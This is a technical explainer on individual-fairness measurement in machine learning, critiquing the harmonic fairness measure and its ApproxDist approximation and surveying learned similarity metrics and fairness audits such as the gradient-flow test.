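H/√(H² + 1) − 1 ≤ df ≤ √(H² + 1)/H − 1.

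| H | Lowest possible df | Highest possible df |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.90 | 9.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.55 | 1.24 |
| 1 | −0.29 | 0.41 |
| 2 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

In the original example H was 0.1, so no classifier could have scored above 9.05 on those four people. Adding U raised H to 2, so no classifier could have scored above 0.12, however it treated Q. These limits also make scores hard to compare between datasets, because a score of 0.1 is almost the worst possible when H is 2 but very low when H is 0.1.

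Real data can easily reach the lower rows of the table. Suppose each category of a feature has its own yes-or-no column. Two people with different occupations then differ in two columns and are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. If they also differ in marital status, they are at least 2 apart. H is therefore at least 2 if even one person differs from everyone in the other group on two or more categorical features. Proxies make such people more common. In a segregated city, for example, postcode columns increase the distance between the groups. This raises H and moves the score towards zero, so HFM is least responsive where the risk of discrimination by proxy may be greatest.

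*Does Machine Bring in Extra Bias in Learning?*, a workshop poster by Bian, Luo and Xu (2024), plots maximum distances from about 1 to 4 on the researchers' own datasets, and the published scores are correspondingly small. One experiment used LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, on five datasets about promotion, credit, income and reoffending. Four datasets have two sensitive attributes and one has a single attribute, giving nine mean scores for the maximum version of the measure. With base-ten logarithms, these range from −0.0185 to 0. Taken at face value, they indicate that the models added no bias, but at distances this large, the scores would have been small even for a model that discriminated heavily.

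The average version avoids the influence of a single outlier, but if most people are far from the other group, a changed prediction still adds little to their nearest distances. It adds at most 0.90 for a person 0.1 away, and at most 0.24 for a person 2 away. If everybody were 2 away, the average score would have to lie between −0.11 and 0.11. The poster plots average distances from about 0.5 to 2.5, so the average score is also limited to a narrow range on some of the data.

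Bian and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the Hausdorff distance. The first is that the data space is a Hausdorff space, but so is every space with a distance, so this gives no reason to prefer the Hausdorff distance to another. The second is that the Hausdorff distance measures the worst case, which they argue guards against overly optimistic results. This would be a good argument for reporting D_f alone. In the ratio, however, the denominator is also a worst-case distance, and a larger denominator lowers the score and makes the result more optimistic.

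### Zeros and negative scores

Bian and Luo report "many zeros and even negative values" in practice and leave open how to interpret them. The bounds explain why scores cluster near zero, and the formula explains some of the exact zeros and the signs.

When the same pair of people determines both D and D_f, the score depends only on whether their labels agree and whether their predictions agree. The score is zero if both agree, as with P and U, or if both differ. It is negative if the labels differ and the predictions agree. A single unusual person can therefore produce a zero or negative score that barely reflects how the model treats everyone else.

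A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction cannot score above zero. Its prediction column adds nothing to any distance, so D_f = H, and H is never greater than D. A lender who refuses every applicant would therefore appear either to add no bias or to reduce it. Constant predictions also satisfy individual fairness.

The LightGBM experiment seems to contain a real case. On data about violent reoffending, the model's accuracy was about 84%, but its F1 score, which is low when a model finds few of the positive cases, was about 2 out of 100. It apparently gave almost everyone the more common prediction. This dataset produced the two lowest average HFM scores in the experiment, −0.056 for sex and −0.079 for race. The likelier explanation for these scores is that the model had barely learned to tell people apart, although under the rule for reading signs they suggest the largest reduction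 in bias.

Some negative scores reflect an improvement. Suppose two groups have identical finances, but the labels come from loan officers who approved everybody in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Each person's nearest counterpart has the same finances and the opposite label, so D = 1. A model that makes the same decision for people with the same finances removes this disparity. It has D_f = 0 and scores −1, the lowest possible. But a model that refuses everybody also scores −1, so an analyst cannot tell from the score alone whether the improvement is worth having.

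### Biased labels

The loan officers' labels also show the most serious limit of the comparison. A model that copies their decisions exactly has D_f = D, so it scores 0 however biased those decisions are. The same is true of any model whose predictions all equal the recorded labels, because D and D_f are then the same calculation.

Now suppose a model reverses the officers' decisions, approving everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. Each person's nearest counterpart again has the opposite outcome, so D_f = 1 and the score is 0. The measure gives the same result whichever group the model excludes.

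A yes-or-no classifier that contradicts every label scores exactly 0, the same as one that matches every label, because only the difference between two people's predictions enters the distance. Turning every approval into a refusal and vice versa leaves all those differences the same size. HFM does not check accuracy, so a zero does not mean that predictions resemble the labels.

Bian and Luo acknowledge that HFM evaluates only the extra bias introduced in learning, so it may fail to reveal discrimination already in the data if the learning process adds none. They say a score of zero is not enough to call a model fair and advise using other fairness measures alongside HFM. The conclusion of the 2024 version did not mention these limits.

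They defend the design on the grounds that it separates the model's contribution from the inherited disparity. That is a reasonable goal when the labels are trustworthy. If the label records whether a borrower repaid, for example, a model that widens the gap between similar people has introduced an error that needs explaining. But the baseline may itself be the product of discrimination if the label records whether a loan officer approved the application or whether the police arrested someone, and the formula treats both kinds of label the same way.

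### Straight lines in place of a manifold

Despite its full name, "harmonic fairness measure via manifolds", HFM does not estimate a manifold. The researchers publish software called ApproxBias, and its tutorial, ApproxBias' *Getting started*, shows the procedure in code. It joins the labels to the non-sensitive features as one more column, does the same with the predictions, and passes both tables to a function that calculates distances. It does not build a neighbour graph, train an autoencoder or estimate an intrinsic dimension. ApproxBias' *Methodology* accordingly describes the measures as built on the "Euclidean Hausdorff distance", which is the ambient distance between samples. (A later trial replaces the features in D_f with a neural network's representations, but it doesn't estimate a manifold either.)

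Bian and Luo treat the distance between the two samples as an approximation of the distance between the two groups' manifolds. Its accuracy depends on how densely the samples cover the manifolds. Each test set in the experiments contained a fifth of the records, which for the credit data is 200 people, about 30 of them in the smaller age group. With so few people and 59 columns, many applicants will lack a close counterpart because nobody like them was in the sample. Sparse sampling therefore raises H and narrows the range of possible scores.

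If the groups are thoroughly mixed, the average version loses little accuracy by using straight-line distances instead of distances along the manifold. But the maximum version depends on the individual farthest from the other group. A straight line is most likely to leave the manifold over a long distance, so curvature can matter most for the distance that determines this score.

Bian and Luo note that they could have used other distances, because any two distances derived from norms (standard ways of measuring a vector's length) agree up to constant factors. This guarantees that the distances agree on when D is zero, but the scores can still differ, and so can a person's nearest counterpart. If we add up the absolute differences on each column instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares, D_f in the four-person example becomes 1.1 and the score becomes 10 instead of 9.05.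 With 100 columns, the two distances between a pair of people can differ by a factor of 10. The guarantee doesn't cover geodesic distance, which generally doesn't come from a norm.

The coding of the labels matters even more. With labels of 0 and 1, a changed decision counts as much as the largest possible difference on one rescaled feature. If the lender makes the same decisions but records approval as 10 instead of 1, D in the four-person example stays at 0.1, but D_f rises to about 10 and the score to about 99.

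With more than two possible outcomes, the numbering introduces an order that may not exist. Suppose a bank codes "refuse" as 1, "approve" as 2 and "refer to a manager" as 3. Two identical applicants are 1 apart if the model refuses one and approves the other, but 2 apart if it refuses one and refers the other. Swapping the last two codes reverses these distances. An analyst can avoid the problem by giving each outcome its own column, but must still decide how large a difference in features should count as much as a different decision.

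## How can the distance between groups be computed on large datasets?

The direct way to find everyone's nearest counterpart is to measure the distance from each member of one group to each member of the other. Groups of *n*₀ and *n*₁ people require *n*₀ × *n*₁ distances. If the groups are equal in size, this is *n*²/4, where *n* is the total number of people, so doubling the number of records quadruples the work. Splitting the Income data by sex gives groups of 20,380 and 9,782 people, and therefore about 199 million distances, each over roughly 99 columns. Computing HFM requires doing this once with the labels and again with each model's predictions.

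Bian and Luo therefore propose an approximation, ApproxDist, which measures only a small share of these distances.

### ApproxDist step by step

The algorithm places everybody on a line and looks for each person's nearest counterpart only among the people who land nearby.

1. Choose a random weight, positive or negative, for each non-sensitive feature and for the column of labels or predictions. Scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1.
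2. Multiply each person's values by the weights and add up the results. The total is the person's position on the line.
3. Sort everyone by position.
4. For each person, find up to *m*₂ of the closest members of the other group on each side. Measure the full distance to each of them, using every column, and keep the smallest.
5. Take the largest of these distances over everybody. This ends one round.
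6. Run *m*₁ rounds with new random weights and return the smallest result.

The gap between two people on the line never exceeds the true distance between them, so people who are close together always land close together. People who are far apart may also land close together by chance, so the fourth step checks several neighbours and measures the distance to each using all the columns.

The four loan applicants from the previous section show how this works. P and Q belong to group 0, and R and T to group 1. Suppose *m*₂ = 1. The first round weights the credit score by 0.5 and the prediction by −0.5, and the second weights both by 0.5.

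| Person | Credit score | Prediction | Position, round 1 | Position, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| R | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| T | 0.7 | 1 | −0.15 | 0.85 |

T's true nearest counterpart is Q, 1.005 away. In round 1, P lands closer to T than Q does, so the algorithm measures only the distance to P, which is 1.118. No point other than T has a distance above 0.4, so the round returns 1.118. In round 2, Q lands closest to T and the round returns 1.005. ApproxDist keeps the smaller result, 1.005, which is correct.

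Each round calculates *n* positions, sorts them in about *n* log *n* steps, and measures at most 2*m*₂*n* distances. The running time is therefore proportional to *m*₁*n*(log *n* + *m*₂). If *m*₁ stays fixed and *m*₂ grows no faster than log *n*, the running time grows as *n* log *n*, so doubling the number of records slightly more than doubles it. Bian and Luo set *m*₁ to 25 and *m*₂ to 2 lg *n*, rounded up. If lg is the base-ten logarithm, *m*₂ is 9 for the Income data, and ApproxDist measures at most 25 × 18 × 30,162 ≈ 13.6 million distances, about a fifteenth as many as the direct calculation.

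### How often a projection misleads

Placing points on a line in this way is called a random projection. Bian and Luo prove a lemma about how often it reverses the order of two distances. Let *r*₁ be the distance from a person to one counterpart and *r*₂ the distance to another who is farther away. If every direction for the line is equally likely, the chance that the farther counterpart lands at least as close is at most

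(*r*₁/*r*₂) / √(1 + (*r*₁/*r*₂)²),

which is slightly less than *r*₁/*r*₂. If one counterpart is 0.1 away and the other is 1 away, the ratio is 0.1 and the chance is at most 0.0995. If the two are equally far away, the chance is one half.

The lemma covers one pair of counterparts, but a large dataset contains many pairs. Suppose an applicant has one counterpart 0.1 away and 1,000 others 1 away. On average, up to about 100 of the others could land closer than the true nearest counterpart. With *m*₂ = 9, the algorithm checks at most 18 people, so a single round can easily miss that counterpart.

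### What the probability bound guarantees

Bian and Luo also derive a bound for the whole algorithm, on the assumption that the records are spread evenly through the feature space. Let *k* + 1 be the number of columns, V the volume of a ball of radius 1 in that many dimensions, and μ the number of records in a ball whose radius is the true distance between the groups. The probability that ApproxDist returns at most α times the true distance is at least

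1 − [ (πμ/(*m*₂V)) × ((1 + *n*/μ)^(1/(*k*+1)) − α) ]^*m*₁.

To choose *m*₁ and *m*₂, they simplify this to 1 − *c* × 10^(−λ), where *c* is treated as a constant and

λ = *m*₁ × (lg *m*₂ − lg *n*/(*k* + 1)).

For the Income data, lg 30,162 is about 4.48. Dividing this by 99 columns gives 0.045, and lg 9 is about 0.954, so λ ≈ 25 × (0.954 − 0.045) ≈ 23.

This does not guarantee a failure rate of one in 10²³, because *c* contains the factor (πμ/V)^*m*₁ and V is tiny in high dimensions. In 99 dimensions, V is about 10⁻³⁹. Even with μ = 1, *c* is then around 10⁹⁸⁸, so the simplified bound is far below zero and guarantees nothing.

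The full formula does give a guarantee when α is large enough. With μ = 1, the term (1 + *n*/μ)^(1/99) is about 1.11, so the formula guarantees an answer within 11% of the true distance. The guarantee is this tight because evenly spread points in 99 dimensions are nearly all the same distance away. If the nearest counterpart is 2 away and all the others are at most 2.22 away, the error is at most 11% whichever one the algorithm finds.

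Real records cluster, so an applicant may have one close counterpart 0.1 away while everyone else is at least 2 away. Missing that counterpart multiplies the applicant's computed distance by at least 20. The assumption that records fill the space evenly also contradicts the manifold hypothesis, which places them on a thin surface within it.

The proof also covers only the person whose nearest distance equals the distance between the groups. The fifth step takes the largest estimate over everybody, so a bad estimate for anyone else can still make a round's result wrong. Suppose two people are each 0.1 from their nearest counterpart. Round 1 estimates 0.1 for the first person and 0.4 for the second, and round 2 does the reverse. ApproxDist returns 0.4, although the two rounds together found both correct distances. Keeping each person's smallest distance across all rounds, and taking the largest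 only at the end, would return 0.1. This change could never make the estimate worse, and it requires storing only one extra number per person.

### Errors in the fairness score

ApproxDist can overestimate the distance between groups but never underestimate it, because every distance it measures is to a real member of the other group, who cannot be closer than the nearest one. The last step therefore keeps the smallest result instead of the average.

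HFM divides one such estimate by another, so it can be too high or too low. If the algorithm had stopped after round 1 in the example above, it would have found the correct distance of 0.1 with the labels but 1.118 with the predictions, and the score would have been 10.2 instead of 9.05. An overestimate with the labels lowers the score. Suppose the true distances are 2 with labels and 2.02 with predictions, for a score of 0.01. If ApproxDist overestimates only the distance with labels by 2%, the score becomes −0.01, and the model appears to reduce bias instead of adding it.

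The approximation preserves the infinite scores that are strong evidence of disparate treatment. Two people with identical records land in the same place whatever the weights, so the algorithm finds exact counterparts, and its estimate is zero whenever the true distance is zero.

### Accuracy and speed in experiments

Bian and Luo compared ApproxDist with direct computation on test sets from their five datasets. The approximate distances correlated highly with the exact ones, and the line of best fit was close to the line of perfect agreement. The relative error shrank as the distance grew. Increasing *m*₂ made the estimates more accurate, whereas Bian and colleagues found that increasing *m*₁ had less effect on accuracy and more on running time. It is therefore better to use extra computing time to check more neighbours than to run more rounds.

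A high correlation is weaker evidence for accurate scores than for accurate distances. The distances in these datasets vary widely, so errors of a few percent would barely lower the correlation. But a 2% error in one distance changes a base-ten HFM score by 0.0086, nearly half the size of the most extreme mean score for the maximum version in the LightGBM experiment.

The time saved depends on the size of the dataset. The table gives the estimated number of distances each method measures on a test set with a fifth of the records and the same proportion of each sex as the full data.

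| Test set | People | Direct computation | ApproxDist, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 200 | 8,600 | 50,000 |
| Violent reoffending | 802 | 106,000 | 241,000 |
| Reoffending | 1,233 | 234,000 | 432,000 |
| Income | 6,032 | 8.0 million | 2.4 million |

By this count, only Income is large enough for the approximation to save work. Running times also depend on the software, but the reported results follow a similar pattern. Bian and Luo found the savings most satisfactory on large datasets such as Income, and concluded that direct computation is quick enough on small ones.

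They also tested EarlyBreak, an exact algorithm that Taha and Hanbury published in 2015. EarlyBreak keeps track of the largest nearest-neighbour distance found so far. If this is 1.2 and the algorithm finds that a new person has a counterpart 0.8 away, it can skip that person's remaining counterparts, because the person's nearest distance cannot raise the maximum. Checking people in random order helps it find such counterparts early, but in the worst case it still has to measure every pair. Both algorithms were faster than direct computation, and ApproxDist usually took less time than EarlyBreak. The comparison covers only the maximum version of HFM, because the average version needs everybody's nearest distance, so EarlyBreak could not skip any counterparts.

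### Several attributes and many values

For data with several sensitive attributes, Bian and colleagues add an outer procedure, ExtendDist, which runs ApproxDist once for each attribute and combines the results as the extended measure requires. This multiplies the running time by the number of attributes, but the time still grows as *n* log *n*. The runs are independent, so they can run in parallel. The researchers used three processor cores and reported a considerable speed-up with no loss of accuracy.

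They also changed ApproxDist to use two perpendicular directions in each round. This doubles the number of projections but brought no clear benefit for attributes with two values. The original version correlated slightly better with the exact maximum distances and was about as fast or faster.

Bian and colleagues say the main limitation of their algorithms is that they run slowly on attributes with many values. The two reoffending datasets have far fewer records than Income but sometimes took as long or longer, which they attribute to race having six values there and five in Income. One extra value is a small difference to explain so large an effect, and their formula for running time does not include the number of values. The number of columns may matter more. The larger reoffending dataset has about a fifth as many records as Income but four times as many columns, so each distance takes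 about four times as long to calculate. The *n* log *n* formula leaves this out because it treats the number of columns as fixed.

### Millions of records

Later work on the Hausdorff distance suggests that exact computation remains practical for datasets much larger than these. *ProHD* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) timed several methods on physics data with 28 columns, using a 64-core machine. Three exact methods took from about 10 seconds on the smaller comparisons to over 300 seconds for two sets of a million points each. A fourth was faster, even though it measured every pair, using a highly optimised software library. The smallest comparison involved 1.25 billion pairs, about six times as many as the whole Income dataset split by sex. An analyst with similar equipment could therefore calculate HFM exactly on Income and avoid the approximation error.

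For larger data, their own method, ProHD, chooses its directions from the data instead of at random, using the line between the two groups' averages and the directions in which the data vary most. It keeps only the points at the extremes of each direction and computes the Hausdorff distance between those. On the two sets of a million points, it took 4.8 seconds, with an error of 2.3% in one experiment and under 0.5% in another. Taking a random sample of the points was faster but gave errors above 24%, because a sample easily misses the few points that determine the Hausdorff distance.

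Fu and colleagues state that ProHD never overestimates the distance, but their proof concerns distances along the chosen lines. The algorithm instead measures full distances between the points it keeps. Its result can be too small if it discards the person farthest from the other group, or too large if it discards someone's nearest counterpart. If an analyst used ProHD for HFM, each of the two distances in the ratio could therefore be too small or too large.

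## Can the right measure of similarity be learned, and a model tested against it?

Computing a distance exactly is useful only if the distance reflects the right differences, and distances over raw features often don't. If the data has a yes-or-no column for each postcode and a single one for past default, two applicants who differ only in postcode are 1.41 apart, while two who differ only in past default are 1 apart. The distance therefore gives more weight to a possible proxy for race than to strong evidence about repayment. It would also include the day of the week each person applied, if the lender recorded it.

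A fair metric should leave out the postcode and the day of the week. Researchers have tried to learn such metrics from data and human judgments, and then to test models against them.

### Giving a direction zero weight

Most of this work uses the Mahalanobis distance,

d(*x*, *x′*) = √( (*x* − *x′*)ᵀ Σ (*x* − *x′*) ).

Σ is a table of weights with one row and one column for each feature, chosen so that no squared distance is negative. It gives the ambient distance when it has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

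Suppose the only features are a postcode score and savings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Σ gives the postcode score a weight of 0 and savings a weight of 1. Applicants at (0.2, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.6) are then 0.7 apart in a straight line but 0 apart under the metric, so they must receive the same prediction.

Sensitive differences are seldom confined to one column. Suppose that, in this lender's data, a difference in race typically goes with a difference of 0.3 in postcode score and 0.4 in savings. Giving zero weight to that direction leaves

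d = |0.8 × (difference in postcode score) − 0.6 × (difference in savings)|.

| Difference in postcode score | Difference in savings | Ambient distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

The first two people now count as "the same", although one has considerably more savings, which may well affect repayment. Whether a lender should ignore that difference is a moral and legal question that the algebra can't settle.

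A sensitive subspace is a set of directions to which a similarity metric gives zero weight. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, use a method from earlier work to find one without human judgments. They fit one logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum classifier) to predict sex from the other features and another to predict race. Each regression's weights define a direction, and the metric ignores differences along both directions. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, objects that if a model must be insensitive to protected characteristics, corrective policies such as affirmative action cannot count as fair.

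### Why a linear metric might suit curved data

The same Σ applies everywhere, which is a problem if the data lie on a curved manifold. Suppose the records fill a half ring, where sensitive differences run around the ring and relevant differences run towards or away from its centre. The sensitive direction is vertical at the ends of the half ring and horizontal at the top. A single Σ that gives zero weight to both directions gives zero weight to every difference between people. If a model first converts each record into an angle and a radius, a single Σ can give the angle zero weight everywhere and still count differences in radius.

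Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, rely on deep networks for this conversion. They apply the Mahalanobis distance to φ(*x*), the list of numbers in a network's second-to-last layer, arguing that such layers typically turn curved structure in the raw features into straight structure. They cite work on words and images for this claim but don't test it themselves. In their experiment on income records, they apply the distance directly to the features, so the argument doesn't support the metric there.

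### Learning from people judged comparable

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) points out that experts may know which people should be treated alike but still struggle to express this as a numerical metric. Mukherjee and co-authors therefore infer Σ from examples in two ways.

Their first algorithm, FACE, starts from groups of people whom someone has judged comparable. If the members of a group are alike in everything relevant, most of the variation among them must come from sensitive attributes. FACE subtracts each group's average, finds the few directions in which members vary most, and gives those directions zero weight.

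This goes wrong if the groups are badly chosen. If applicants in a "comparable" group have widely varying incomes, FACE may treat income as a sensitive direction. The error in Σ is, with high probability, at most *b* plus terms that shrink as the sample grows, where

*b* = 1 / (*s*/*r* − 1).

Here *s* is the smallest variance along the sensitive directions and *r* is the largest variance from everything else. If *s* is 11 times *r*, then *b* = 0.1. If *s* is twice *r*, then *b* = 1, which guarantees nothing, because two tables of this kind cannot differ by more than 1. Collecting data from more people does not reduce *b*.

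The other algorithm, EXPLORE, uses pairs that a judge has labelled comparable or not. It assumes that a pair at distance d is labelled "comparable" with probability 2/(1 + e^(d²)), which is 1 at distance 0, about 0.54 at distance 1 and about 0.04 at distance 2. It searches for the Σ that makes the labels most probable. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend it when judgments are noisy or people disagree.

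They tested both on word embeddings, which represent words as points and had absorbed associations such as European-American names with pleasant words. FACE treated 1,200 popular baby names as one comparable group. EXPLORE used pairs of those names as comparable and pairs of positive and negative words as not. Each removed five of seven unfair associations, in the sense that they were no longer statistically significant, and kept harmless ones such as flowers with pleasant words. (FACE needed 50 directions to do this.)

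For the income data, the researchers used a rule instead of human judgments to decide who was comparable. They called two people comparable if they were of opposite sex and in the same income bracket, and not comparable if their brackets differed. This builds the recorded outcomes into the metric. If discrimination kept a woman's pay below $50,000, the procedure labels her as not comparable to an equally qualified man who earned more than that. The researchers then removed a direction that predicted sex, which may undo part of this effect but not necessarily all of it.

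### Questions for an arbiter

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, learns the distance from the answers of a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field. The method doesn't assume a particular formula for the distance. The arbiter answers some questions with a comparison (is Ana more similar to Ben or to Carl?) and others with a number (how far apart are Ana and Ben?). Numbers are harder to give consistently, so the method uses few of them.

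The method exploits the fact that individual fairness survives if we underestimate distances. A model that treats people alike when they are 0.2 apart on paper certainly complies if they are really 0.3 apart. Choose one person, *r*, as a representative. For any two others,

|D(*r*, *x*) − D(*r*, *y*)| ≤ D(*x*, *y*),

where D is the arbiter's own distance. If *x* is 0.3 from *r* and *y* is 0.5 from *r*, then *x* and *y* are at least 0.2 apart.

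1. Sort everyone by distance from *r*, using only comparisons.
2. Ask for the numerical distances of the first and last people in the list.
3. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen tolerance, split the list in half and repeat step 2 for each half. Otherwise give everyone in the list the first person's distance.

Sorting 1,000 people takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, but the number of numerical questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of people or with the inverse of the tolerance, whichever is larger.

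With only one representative, the method can greatly underestimate distances. If *x* and *y* are both 0.4 from *r*, it estimates the distance between them as 0, although it could be 0.8. The model must then give them identical predictions, which doesn't violate the definition but may make the model much less accurate. Adding representatives and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces the problem.

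### Learning from imperfect comparisons

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numerical questions altogether and allow for mistakes. They return to the Mahalanobis distance and assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons. When a judge decides whether person *i* is more similar to *j* or to *k*,

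P(judge chooses *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d²(*i*, *k*) − d²(*i*, *j*)))).

If the squared distances to *j* and *k* are 1 and 3, the judge chooses *j* 88% of the time. If the distances are equal, the judge is equally likely to choose either.

The algorithm looks for a table A such that AAᵀ = Σ, where A has fewer columns than there are features.

1. For each person *i*, treat the answers as a tournament among everyone else. An existing ranking algorithm, Rank Centrality, converts the results into estimates of the squared distances from *i*, apart from an unknown constant.
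2. Remove the constants and use a matrix calculation (a generalised eigenvector problem) to find a first estimate of A.
3. Improve A by gradient descent, repeatedly making small changes that make the observed answers more probable.

Gradient descent can get stuck if it starts in the wrong place, so much of the proof shows that the second step gives it a starting point close enough to the true value. After T rounds with *n* people, the error in Σ is then at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/*n*. The theorem requires that the features are fairly well-behaved and that a fixed share of all possible questions are answered.

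That last requirement is hard to meet. The experiments used 120 people with 20 features each, and a randomly generated true metric that depended on only three combinations of those features. They sampled half of all possible triplets, about 840,000, and simulated the answers with the Bradley–Terry model. A human judge who took five seconds over each triplet would need around 1,170 hours, and doubling the number of people multiplies the questions by eight. The metric has only about 60 unknown numbers, so far fewer answers might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

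With these answers, the estimates quickly approached the true metric. Olson and colleagues then trained classifiers to be fair under the learned metric and checked their fairness under the true one. One check used the average loss ratio from the gradient-flow test below. This ratio differed by less than 1% between the two metrics on all but one dataset, where it differed by 6.2%.

Individual fairness, however, must hold for every pair, so the other check found the pair with the largest difference in predictions relative to their distance. On credit card data this ratio was 2.47 under the learned metric and 0.95 under the true one. On one artificial dataset it was 13.6 and 26.1 respectively, so the worst violation was about twice as bad as the learned metric indicated. The researchers point out that this measure is unstable, because a tiny error in a small distance changes the ratio a great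 deal. But people who are very close under the true metric also have the strongest case for equal treatment.

### Whose judgments?

Metrics are harder to learn from real people's judgments than from simulated ones. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked 20 Americans who had served on juries to assess 200 defendants from a dataset on COMPAS, a tool that courts use to predict reoffending. Metrics learned from the answers were clearly better than straight-line distance at predicting which defendants a participant would rate more alike, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves. Participants also differed widely. One would have granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, and at least one other would have granted it to none.

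Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, tested whether race, sex and age belong in the metric. They showed 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants with very similar criminal records, one classed as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants who saw only the criminal records rated the difference in classification as fair 54% of the time. The figure was 56% with race added, 54% with sex and 58% with age, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The researchers also considered participants' written reasons and American law, and concluded that the metric should count age and sex but ignore race.

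The 54% may matter more than that conclusion. The researchers had selected these pairs as highly similar, yet raters accepted opposite predictions for them in more than half of the ratings. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that similarity between people is an "essentially contested construct", and we would expect this result if that is true.

Fleisher's more serious objection is that arbiters may share implicit biases, which would make their errors systematic and, unlike disagreement, hard to see in the data. Collecting more answers averages out random mistakes but not a shared bias. If every arbiter sees applicants from a poor district as less reliable, the Bradley–Terry algorithm will still converge as guaranteed, but on a metric that treats the district as a relevant difference. A model that penalises applicants from that district could then pass as fair.

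Ilvento had anticipated part of this, and proposes asking arbiters whether a sensitive attribute should affect a particular judgment. If they say no, other arbiters answer the same question with the attribute removed or changed, and any difference in the answers needs explaining. Learning a separate metric from each arbiter also makes it possible to drop one later. Ilvento admits this is not a complete solution. It should work reasonably well when arbiters react to race itself, but if they react to the district, hiding race may not change their answers.

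Mukherjee and co-authors have a more modest aim. They think people mostly agree about what is fair in many fields, and that a learned metric can at least address the biases everyone recognises. This is a reasonable argument for using learned metrics to improve models, but a weaker one for using them to conclude that a model does not discriminate, because the metric will miss biases that nobody recognises. Fleisher adds that someone must decide which features are relevant before anyone can judge similarity.

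### Searching for the worst nearby distribution

Once an auditor has chosen a metric, checking every pair in a sample may still miss violations, because the sample may not contain the right pairs. Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, instead ask how much worse a model could perform if we replaced people with similar people. Let P be the distribution of records and labels, and let the loss measure how wrong the model is about a person. The audit value is

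the maximum, over all distributions Q with W(Q, P) ≤ ε, of (average loss under Q − average loss under P).

W is a Wasserstein distance whose transport cost is the squared fair distance, and ε is a small budget. Changing a person's label has infinite cost. If the model treats similar people alike, the auditor can't raise the loss much within the budget.

The auditor needs only the model's outputs, but the method works only when the list of possible records is finite. The calculation is then a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The result has sampling error, so the researchers form confidence intervals by recalculating it on many random resamples. Standard resampling can fail because the result is a maximum, so they use variants that remain valid.

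In their case study, a logistic regression predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data. The metric set the distance between two people to 0 if they differed only in race or sex, and to infinity otherwise. The loss was 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With these choices, the audit value is the share of people for whom the model's prediction is right but would be wrong if their race or sex were different. Over 50 repetitions, it averaged 0.06, and the lower end of the confidence interval averaged 0.05.

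The search also identifies the people affected. In one audit, they included 50 men over 45 whom the model correctly predicted would reoffend. It would have predicted that women with the same records would not.

The model failed under the researchers' limit of 0.0365, which they based on estimates of the share of American prisoners who are innocent. That choice is hard to defend, because wrongful convictions have many causes and we can't infer from their overall rate how many errors due to race or sex a court should accept. The metric is also narrow. A model that discriminated only through proxies would have an audit value of 0, because changing race or sex alone would not alter its predictions.

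### The gradient-flow test

Maity and colleagues extend the approach to continuous features such as income. They start with a real person, *x*₀, whose true label is *y*₀, and move the record gradually in the direction that raises the model's loss fastest, with a penalty for moving away under the fair metric:

d*X*/d*t* = ∇[ loss(*f*(*X*), *y*₀) − λ d²(*X*, *x*₀) ], starting from *X*(0) = *x*₀.

Here *f* is the model, ∇ gives the direction and rate of steepest increase, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Movement in a sensitive direction is not penalized. The process stops at a fixed time T, and the auditor divides the loss at the end point by the loss at the start. A ratio near 1 means the search found no similar person whom the model treats much worse.

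The audit value is now the average ratio in the whole population. The null hypothesis is that it is at most δ. With a sample of *n* people, let *S* be the mean ratio and V its standard deviation. The test statistic is

Tₙ = *S* − *z*V/√*n*,

where *z* is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis, and with it the model's claim to be fair, if Tₙ > δ. Suppose δ = 1.25, *S* = 1.40 and V = 1. With 100 people Tₙ is 1.24 and the model passes, whereas with 400 it is 1.32 and the model fails.

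Maity and colleagues adapt the value of 1.25 from the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. They turn this into a limit of five-fourths on the increase in loss. But the rule concerns groups' selection rates, so it does little to justify a limit on individual losses.

A case study tested four models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000. None of the models used race or sex as an input, and the metric ignored the directions that predicted either. The table gives averages over ten runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else.

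| Model | Balanced accuracy | Tₙ | Runs in which the model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 81.7% | 3.68 | 10 |
| Network with the sensitive subspace removed from its inputs | 82.5% | 1.66 | 9 |
| Model trained for group fairness | 80.0% | 5.71 | 10 |
| Model trained for individual fairness | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0 |

The ordinary network's failure shows that its predictions were still sensitive to features that correlate with race and sex, even though race and sex themselves were left out. The last model's success is less informative because the model was trained to do what the test measures, using a metric built in the same way as the auditor's but from different records.

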